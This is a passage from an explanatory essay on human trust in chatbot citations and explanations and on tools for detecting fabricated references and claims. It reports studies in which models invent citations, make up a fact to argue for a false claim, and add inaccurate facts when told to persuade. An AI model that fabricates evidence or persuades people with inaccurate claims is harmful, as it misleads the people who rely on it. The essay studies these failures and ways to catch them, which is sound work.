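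Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In an analysis that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so even the larger effect is small.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence for this is weak. When they directly compared random citations with no citations, they included only those randomly cited answers whose citations participants had checked, and they found no significant difference. They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

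The gap in trust between relevant and random citations is also puzzling, because participants rarely checked the citations. These appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over a number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the other 90%, random citations looked the same as relevant ones. If the whole gap of 0.27 points came from the checked answers, trust in those would have had to fall by nearly 3 points, yet answers with checked random citations still averaged 7.55. Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the gap. The study is better evidence that citation numbers raise trust among people who rarely check the sources.

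Participants chose whether to check the citations. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check, so the lower ratings don't show that checking reduced trust. Those who checked a random citation didn't trust later answers significantly less. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to assign some participants to open the links.

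Later studies also found that few people check citations. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. Their satisfaction stayed high even with systems whose references were less accurate. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them.

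Opening the sources seems to help. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more confident, and that people who verified them were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on answers too much.

Researchers and reviewers also take references on trust. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 77% of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, but its results are consistent with the audits that found fabricated references in papers at leading conferences.

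### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). The questions came from academic subjects and trivia quizzes. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models.

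In one experiment, 122 participants saw the models' unedited explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations failed to convey much of what those probabilities indicated about likely errors.

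The choice of questions may have caused some of the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many hard questions, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

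In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People believed longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version.

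Participants believed answers worded "I am not sure" much less than answers worded "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy. This suggests that matching the wording to the internal probability would help readers, but not when a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

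### Explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues gave 80 people 20 claims each and asked which were true. People had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half were false. Some participants had no help, while others could read passages from Wikipedia, an explanation GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, or both. Another group saw two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

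Participants were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with one explanation. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The explanation looks like the better tool on average, but the results were very different for the 22% of claims on which GPT-3.5 gave the wrong verdict.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
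|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Many said the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, which they could notice without an outside source.

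Showing participants explanations for both sides reduced the harm but also much of the benefit. GPT-3.5 could argue for a false claim by inventing a fact. It supported a claim about baseball manager Joe Torre by stating that he ranked third in career wins, but correctly ranked him fifth in its explanation for the other side. Some participants believed the wrong explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so the percentages are uncertain.

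*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar question with a newer model and 162 people. Participants judged answers about three articles on threatened animals, knowing that an AI system had produced them. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B.

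People with the article accepted 72% of the answers, those with the paragraphs accepted 65%, and those with explanations accepted 87%. Combined with the groups' overall accuracy, these rates imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers when they had explanations, about 26% when they had the article, and about 19% when they had the paragraphs. The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the correct answers.

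The design probably exaggerated the effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. That AI sometimes objected anyway, and a reader who asks a second chatbot a neutral question might get more objections. Even so, this experiment and the 2023 one both found that people catch more errors when they read the source text than when they read a model's account of it.

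In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers of different quality, and many chose the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Training a model on human approval can exploit such preferences. Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training made wrong answers more convincing.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

Most of these experiments used a single written answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The models were instructed to argue for the position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

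Supplying facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experiment's conditions.

When the models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. A language model with web search rated 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A participant in the first group would therefore have read roughly ten inaccurate claims, and one in the second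 group about two at most. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with the same number of claims and found no sign that those in which more of the claims were inaccurate changed more minds. They also told one model to make up information, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. But this raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test. A likely explanation for the main result is that a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones, and people who can't tell the difference give both similar weight.

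The strategies differed in more than the number of claims, so the 0.3-point figure may not be the effect of adding one claim. In a later comparison, the instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT much less so.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly varied the amount of text. Their experiments included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and human persuaders who had reached at least the semifinals of major debating competitions. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. They also averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters.

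The researchers then limited the AI to about 50 words per reply and slowed its answers to human speed. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is good evidence that quantity matters, but the test changed both length and speed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts. Practice had led the debaters to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, and their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would be expected to add only about half a point.

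Both studies measured agreement with policies, which depends on values as well as facts. It may be harder to persuade people of a surprising factual claim, such as "naps damage hearing", or easier if they have no prior opinion about it.

### Older research on fluency and detail

Psychologists studied some of these effects long before chatbots existed. They use *fluency* to mean how easily a person can process a statement, which is narrower than good writing. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

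Repetition has a similar effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated plausible statements as more true after seeing them in earlier sessions. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found this even for statements that contradicted facts the participants knew. A chatbot's answer is usually easy to read and may state its main claim several times, so both effects could make readers more likely to believe it. But these experiments used isolated statements, so it is uncertain how much the effects add to belief in a long answer with references.

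Detail can make a story more believable while making it less probable, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, and their average estimate was 0.47%.

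The second event can't be more probable, because whenever it happens, the first happens too. In general,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true) ≤ P(A).

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. A mechanism can do the same for the nap claim. Suppose there is a 1% chance that naps cause hearing loss and, if they do, a 20% chance that reduced blood flow is the reason. The claim with its mechanism then has a 0.2% chance of being true, although it may sound more believable than the claim alone.

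A mechanism can still be evidence for a claim, despite the fallacy. If only people who had studied a real effect could describe how it worked, hearing a mechanism would be a good reason to believe the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same source would supply a mechanism for a false claim.

Irrelevant scientific detail can also make readers rate a bad explanation more highly. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, and others merely restated the finding. The researchers added a logically irrelevant statement about the brain to half of them. Non-experts and students taking a neuroscience course rated the bad explanations much higher when they included this statement, but experts did not.

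This effect has replicated better for text than for pictures. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found it again in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015). Michael, Newman and colleagues tested an earlier finding that brain images make an article more credible. They ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people for *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013) and found little or no effect. Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (2024) and found a small but reliable average effect, which was larger for how satisfying an explanation felt than for how convincing people found it. Readers may therefore feel they understand the nap claim better after reading about blood flow in the inner ear, even if they don't fully believe it.

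### How much detail should count

The size of the error depends on how often a model supplies detailed support for true and false claims. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims like the one about naps are true, and a chatbot writes a detailed, well-referenced case for 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. Someone then checks the claims, for example by looking for a real study that measured what each claim is about, and 80% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones pass. These figures are all illustrative.

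| Claims | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Claims with detailed support | 95 | 8,910 | 1.1% |
| Claims that pass the check | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| Claims that fail the check | 20 | 9,504 | 0.2% |

The detailed support multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it barely changes the reader's belief. Passing the check multiplies them by 0.80/0.04, or 20. If the check's result doesn't depend on how detailed the answer was, a claim with detailed support that passes the check has just under an 18% chance of being true.

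If only 1% of claims are true to begin with, a claim that passes the check is still probably false. Letting fewer false claims pass helps more than passing every true one. If all true claims and 4% of false ones passed, a claim that passed would have about a 20% chance of being true. If 80% of true claims and only 1% of false ones passed, that chance would be about 45%. Checking only that a cited paper exists works much less well if models with web search can find real papers that don't support the claim for most false claims. If 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones passed, the chance would be only 1.5%.

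The 90% figure may be too pessimistic for some models and tasks. GPT-5 "proved" 29% of the false theorems in *BrokenMath*. With 29% in place of 90%, detailed support would raise the chance to about 3%, which is a real gain but much smaller than the gain from the check. Readers can rarely look up the right figure for a given model and subject.

### What detail costs a person and a model

One objection is that people learned to trust detail and references for good reason. A colleague who can name the journal, the number of patients and an odd result in one of the tables has usually read the paper. Ignoring such cues altogether would make readers worse at judging other people's claims.

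The cues work because they are easier for an honest writer to produce than for a dishonest or ignorant one. Somebody who has read the study can copy its hazard ratio in seconds, while somebody who hasn't must either find a suitable study or invent one, keep the made-up figures consistent and risk their reputation if a reader looks them up. The economist Michael Spence made the general point in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where a qualification can identify able workers only if it is harder for less able ones to obtain. A signal that is equally difficult for everyone doesn't separate the groups, even if it is very difficult.

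A model answering from memory can produce an invented hazard ratio as quickly as a real one. There is also no job for it to lose when someone finds a fabricated reference, although its developer may lose customers. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers in benchmarks, which would restore some of the missing deterrent to fabrication.

References from a model that sometimes declines to give them are slightly more informative, since the model may supply them mainly when it has better information. But that link can be weak, as it was for Claude Opus 4.8 in the test of 26 models.

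The same cues are also becoming less reliable in human writing, because people can now easily paste a chatbot's references under their own names, as the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca did. A named author's references still deserve more trust if the author has read the works and can answer questions about them. For the nap claim, a reader could ask which table the figure of 1.4 came from and how the study measured hearing. Someone who had read the study could answer quickly, but a chatbot could too, even if no study existed. The reader would have to find the table to know whether the figure was real.

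## Trials of methods for catching invented evidence

A reader who asks a chatbot which table a figure came from still has to find the table to check the figure. Researchers have tried to automate such checks or replace them with quicker ones, and have measured how often their methods fail.

### Looking up the reference

Checking whether a cited work exists usually starts with its title. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) describes a program that extracts the titles from a paper's reference list and compares each one, character by character, with three databases of computing papers and preprints. The program treats a work as real if its title is at least 90% similar to one in the databases.

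Suppose a real article is called "Daytime Napping Is Associated with Hearing Loss in Older Adults: A Prospective Cohort Study". A reference that leaves out the subtitle is about 69% similar, so the program would flag it. If the article had no subtitle and a model inserted "Not" before "Associated", the similarity would be 94%, and the program would accept the reference even though it reverses the article's finding.

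In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested this program and four others on 104 references that people had already checked by hand. Of these, 33 had a fault, such as a wrong title, wrong authors or an identifier that led nowhere.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
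| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its warnings were useless in this test. This may be because it is designed for papers in one conference's format. HalluCiteChecker missed the most faulty references, probably because it compares only titles. The ranking could easily change with other papers, since 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document. Badalova and Mayr list common problems, including errors in extracting references from PDF files and gaps in the databases.

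False alarms matter most when few references are faulty. If a list of 1,000 references contained 10 faulty ones, RefChecker would catch nearly all of them at these rates, but it would also flag about 500 sound references, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

A failed match is therefore only a reason to search further. *Testing Our Foundations* found 239 references whose titles matched nothing in a large index, and treated them only as possible fabrications, which one or two reviewers then checked by hand.

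Checking a reference's identifier means opening it and comparing the record with the reference. Testing only whether the link works would pass many fabricated references, because their identifiers often lead to real but unrelated papers. Even a perfect check that the cited paper exists would miss citations to real papers that don't support the claim.

### An audit of ten models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used existence checks to measure fabrication and then tested quicker ways to detect it. He collected 69,557 citations from ten small and mid-sized models without web search, on topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software compared each citation with three databases and gave the best match a score out of 100:

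score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement,

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The main results count every citation that scored below 80 as hallucinated. By that rule, the rates ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Lowering the limit from 80 to 65 reduces the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. These lower rates are probably closer to the true fabrication rate. A model with web search found that 71 of 75 citations scoring between 65 and 79 were real works, compared with 8 of 75 scoring below 65. Many of the citations counted as "hallucinated" therefore referred to real works and had, at worst, incorrect details. The formula can also pass citations with invented details, because an exact title and year earn 80 points even if every author is invented.

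Naser concludes that models fabricate citations only because users ask for them. In his control condition, the ten models answered 3,030 prompts without a single citation. But the instructions for that condition told the models not to cite papers, so the result mainly shows that they followed that instruction. Naboulsi's models often gave references when a question came with no instruction about sources, though many of his questions were about particular works, which may have prompted the references.

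The quickest detection test was to check whether different models cited the same title. Titles cited by only one model matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles cited by two models and 95.6% for those cited by three or more. Repeating a prompt to the same model also helped. Titles that appeared in only one of three runs matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two.

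These figures may overstate how well the method works. The fabrication rate was 74.1% for requests for recent papers and 55.0% for requests for foundational ones. Both exceed the overall rate of 41.7%, possibly because the overall figure includes prompts in which the models chose papers from a list they were given. If the agreement figures also include those prompts, some of the agreement resulted from giving the models a list.

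Agreement also favours famous papers. The typical confirmed citation in this audit was to a work cited several hundred times or more, while the typical paper in these fields is cited 50 to 100 times. A little-known study that only one model mentions would fail the test, even though it could be the most relevant one for an unusual claim.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, including the number of authors and the year. Its AUROC was 0.876, and 0.834 on average for models left out of its training, but only 0.672 for Kimi K2.5. One clue was "et al.", which appeared in 22% of verified citations and 5% of hallucinated ones. Since the classifier was trained on labels based on the limit of 80, it partly detects corrupted citations. It could help decide which references to look up first, but it can't establish whether a particular work exists.

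### Copying details from a database

A database can also repair corrupted citations. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for complete references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. The models often seemed to find the right paper and then write its volume or page numbers from memory.

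The remedy was clibib, a program that fetches a paper's official record. In one version, the model could call clibib while it searched. This corrected many errors but also made 4.8% of the previously correct details wrong. In the other version, the model finished its reference first. Software then fetched the record and checked that the titles were similar, and the model revised its reference to match the record. This raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3% and made only 0.8% of the previously correct details wrong.

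The separate lookup works poorly when the model has described the wrong paper. It fully corrected 57.9% of references with one or two isolated errors, but only 2 of the 14 that mostly described another work. It also seems to have started from the correct paper's address or identifier, which someone checking a chatbot's answer may not have. When the models called the program themselves, 11.1% of lookups found no record.

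*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* describes a system that lets a model search a database of computing papers and pick one, then saves the database's own record to a file, so the model never copies the details itself. In a test with 104 vague descriptions of papers, 82.7% of the resulting references were fully correct, compared with 28.2% when the model had only web search. None of the system's references had corrupted details, but 15.7% described the wrong paper, little better than the 18.6% with web search. Checking that the cited paper exists would not catch these errors.

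### Comparing the source with the claim

In a support check, a reader works out what a source would have to show to support a claim, finds the relevant passage and compares the two. People don't always agree on the result. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims. In larger samples, three language models acting as judges agreed with one or the other annotator on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims.

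Agreement was similar in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where models had to back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. An automated judge agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of 70 pairs of claims and quotations, and with a second annotator on 88.6%. The annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. Whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge was stricter.

Automated judges can give very different results on the same material. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), five judges assessed the same AI-written answers. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge.

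The researchers also tested the judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. A small model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the supporting passages but rejected only 54% of the others. GPT-4o accepted 46% of the supporting passages and rejected 92% of the others. At these rates, if 80 of an answer's 100 citations supported their claims, AttrScore would flag about 11 of the 20 bad citations and 8 good ones, while GPT-4o would flag about 18 bad ones and 43 good ones. A reported support rate therefore means little unless someone has compared the judge with human readers.

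Goo and colleagues propose a way to control how many bad citations slip through:

1. Collect citations that people have judged unsupported, and have the automated judge score each one for support.
2. Put the n scores in order from lowest to highest, and choose the share α of bad citations that may go unflagged.
3. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

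With 99 bad citations and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged if it resembles those in the sample. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it may not hold for unusual claims if the sample came from ordinary questions.

Even a careful check of whether a passage supports a claim can miss problems outside that passage, as it would with the bixonimania preprints. When the problems are less obvious, a reader may have to look for other studies that contradict the source.

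### Asking the model again

If a model invented a reference, it may not invent the same details twice. In *Do language models know when they're hallucinating references?* (2024), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues therefore asked the model indirect questions about a reference, such as who wrote it, and compared the answers.

One way to compare two lists of authors is to divide the number of names they share by the total number of distinct names across the two lists. Suppose a chatbot, asked in three new conversations who wrote an article on naps it had cited, answers "Weber and Lin", "Weber and Ortiz" and "Castellano". The overlaps between pairs of answers are 1/3, 0 and 0, which average 0.11, compared with 1 if all three answers were identical.

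According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, these checks reduced the false discovery rate (the share of accepted references that are fabricated) by 20–30%. If that is a proportional reduction and 50 of every 100 accepted references had been fabricated, 35 to 40 of every 100 still would be. References to real papers can also fail, because models often name the paper and its first author correctly but make up the co-authors.

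*Semantic entropy* applies a similar idea to any short answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 as a way to detect confabulations. The user asks a question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as the same answer. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the formula as

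semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the answers in group c. A simple estimate of this is the share of answers in the group. Suppose a chatbot gives the hazard ratio for naps ten times, with 1.4 four times, 1.2 three times, 1.6 twice and 2.0 once. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28.

Ten different answers would give 2.30, and ten identical answers would give 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

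Low entropy is less informative, because a model can repeat the same error every time. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model answered each question ten times, and about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. Their entropy was 0, so no threshold could separate them from correct answers the model gave just as consistently. A model that had learned about bixonimania from the preprints could pass this test easily.

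The method's accuracy also varies with the task. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.825 for the best run of the paper's own method. Researchers who promote a rival method have little reason to get the best results from the older one, so semantic entropy may do better in other tests. Probes of a model's internal activity avoid repeated questioning, but users of commercial chatbots rarely have access to that activity.

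### Data, code and machine-checked proofs

Some checks don't depend on references. If an answer reports a statistical result, a reader can ask for the data and code and rerun the analysis. This shows whether the result follows from the data, but not whether anybody collected the data. Rerunning an analysis of the corneal transplant data that GPT-4 made up would give the same result every time. To catch the fabrication, someone would have to ask the clinic for the original patient records. No published trial appears to have measured how often these requests expose AI-invented evidence.

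A reported figure can sometimes be tested without any data. Suppose the chatbot adds that the 95% confidence interval for its hazard ratio of 1.4 runs from 1.3 to 1.5. An interval that narrow requires many cases of hearing loss. If the cases were divided equally between nappers and others, the usual approximation for the number d in each group is

d ≈ 2 × (3.92 / (ln 1.5 − ln 1.3))² ≈ 1,500.

That means about 3,000 cases among 12,000 people. If the chatbot also said that 400 people developed hearing loss, its figures could not all be right. But a model can also make up consistent figures, so passing this test is only weak evidence that the study exists.

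A proof checker such as Lean provides much stronger evidence about reasoning, and a reader who trusts it doesn't have to follow the argument. However, it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant to prove, so a person still has to confirm that.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a translation can go wrong, using the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, reaches a maximum. This means that there is a point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y in the set. If a translation swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", the statement becomes "for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, and a reader who didn't compare the two statements might think that Lean had checked the theorem. According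 to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept both versions.

*FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways a translation can change a claim, such as adding a condition or weakening the conclusion. Translation errors may be most common where the original is wrong. In a trial of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake that Lean could not process, and the system had silently corrected it, so the formal version could pass even though the student's step was wrong.

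Comparing the statements takes someone who understands the subject, but it usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

### Checking the claim about naps

Suppose a reader asks the chatbot for better references on naps and hearing loss, and this time it gives two that exist. One is a study of naps and heart disease in 12,000 people, and the other is about hearing loss in factory workers. The chatbot still says that naps damage hearing by reducing blood flow in the inner ear, and gives the same hazard ratio of 1.4.

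It makes sense to start with the quickest check, because a reference that doesn't exist needs no further reading.

| Check | Result | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Look up both references | The titles, authors and identifiers match | Both works are real |
| Read both papers | The heart study didn't test hearing, and its ratio of 1.4 is for heart disease. The factory study didn't ask about naps. Neither measured blood flow in the inner ear | The figure belongs to a different claim, and the mechanism has no source |
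| Ask for the hazard ratio in ten new conversations | The answer is 1.4 every time | The model repeats the same mistake, so its consistency is no reason to trust the figure |
| Rerun the heart study's analysis | The ratio is again 1.4 | The heart disease result is reproducible, but the data can't test the claim about hearing |

A reader who stopped after the first check could easily become more confident in the claim without good reason. Someone who asked the chatbot again instead of reading the papers would make the same mistake. Reading the papers is the step that exposes the problem here.

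The mechanism could still be true, since the two papers don't contradict it. To test the claim, the reader would need a study that recorded people's naps and tested their hearing over several years. A researcher with such data could compare nappers with non-nappers of the same age, which would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

### When the references are sound but the conclusion is new

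Now suppose the chatbot finds another two suitable papers. One shows that blood pressure falls during naps, and the other shows that cutting off the blood supply to an animal's inner ear kills the cells that detect sound. Both studies are valid, and the chatbot describes them correctly, but it then concludes that naps cause hearing loss.

Each of the chatbot's premises now has a real source that supports it, but neither paper shows that the conclusion follows. A fall in blood pressure might not reduce blood flow in the inner ear, because blood vessels can widen to compensate. Even if the flow did fall, a small drop for an hour might do no harm, although stopping it completely kills cells.

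An automated support check can't determine whether the chatbot's conclusion is correct. Both premises pass when the check compares each with its source. The conclusion fails when compared with the two papers, but a real discovery would also fail, because no existing paper would state it yet. Goo and colleagues offer a guarantee about how many unsupported citations their method catches, but they say explicitly that it doesn't cover whether a conclusion is correct.

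A proof checker would not help much either. Somebody could write in Lean that naps reduce blood flow in the inner ear, that any such reduction damages hearing, and that naps therefore damage hearing. Lean would accept the argument because the conclusion follows from the assumptions, even though those assumptions contain everything that was in doubt.

Researchers have to test the missing steps directly. They could measure blood flow in the inner ear before and during a nap, and compare any drop with the smallest drop known to damage hearing. If the flow barely changed, this explanation of how naps cause hearing loss would be wrong, even though both references were real and the chatbot had described them correctly.
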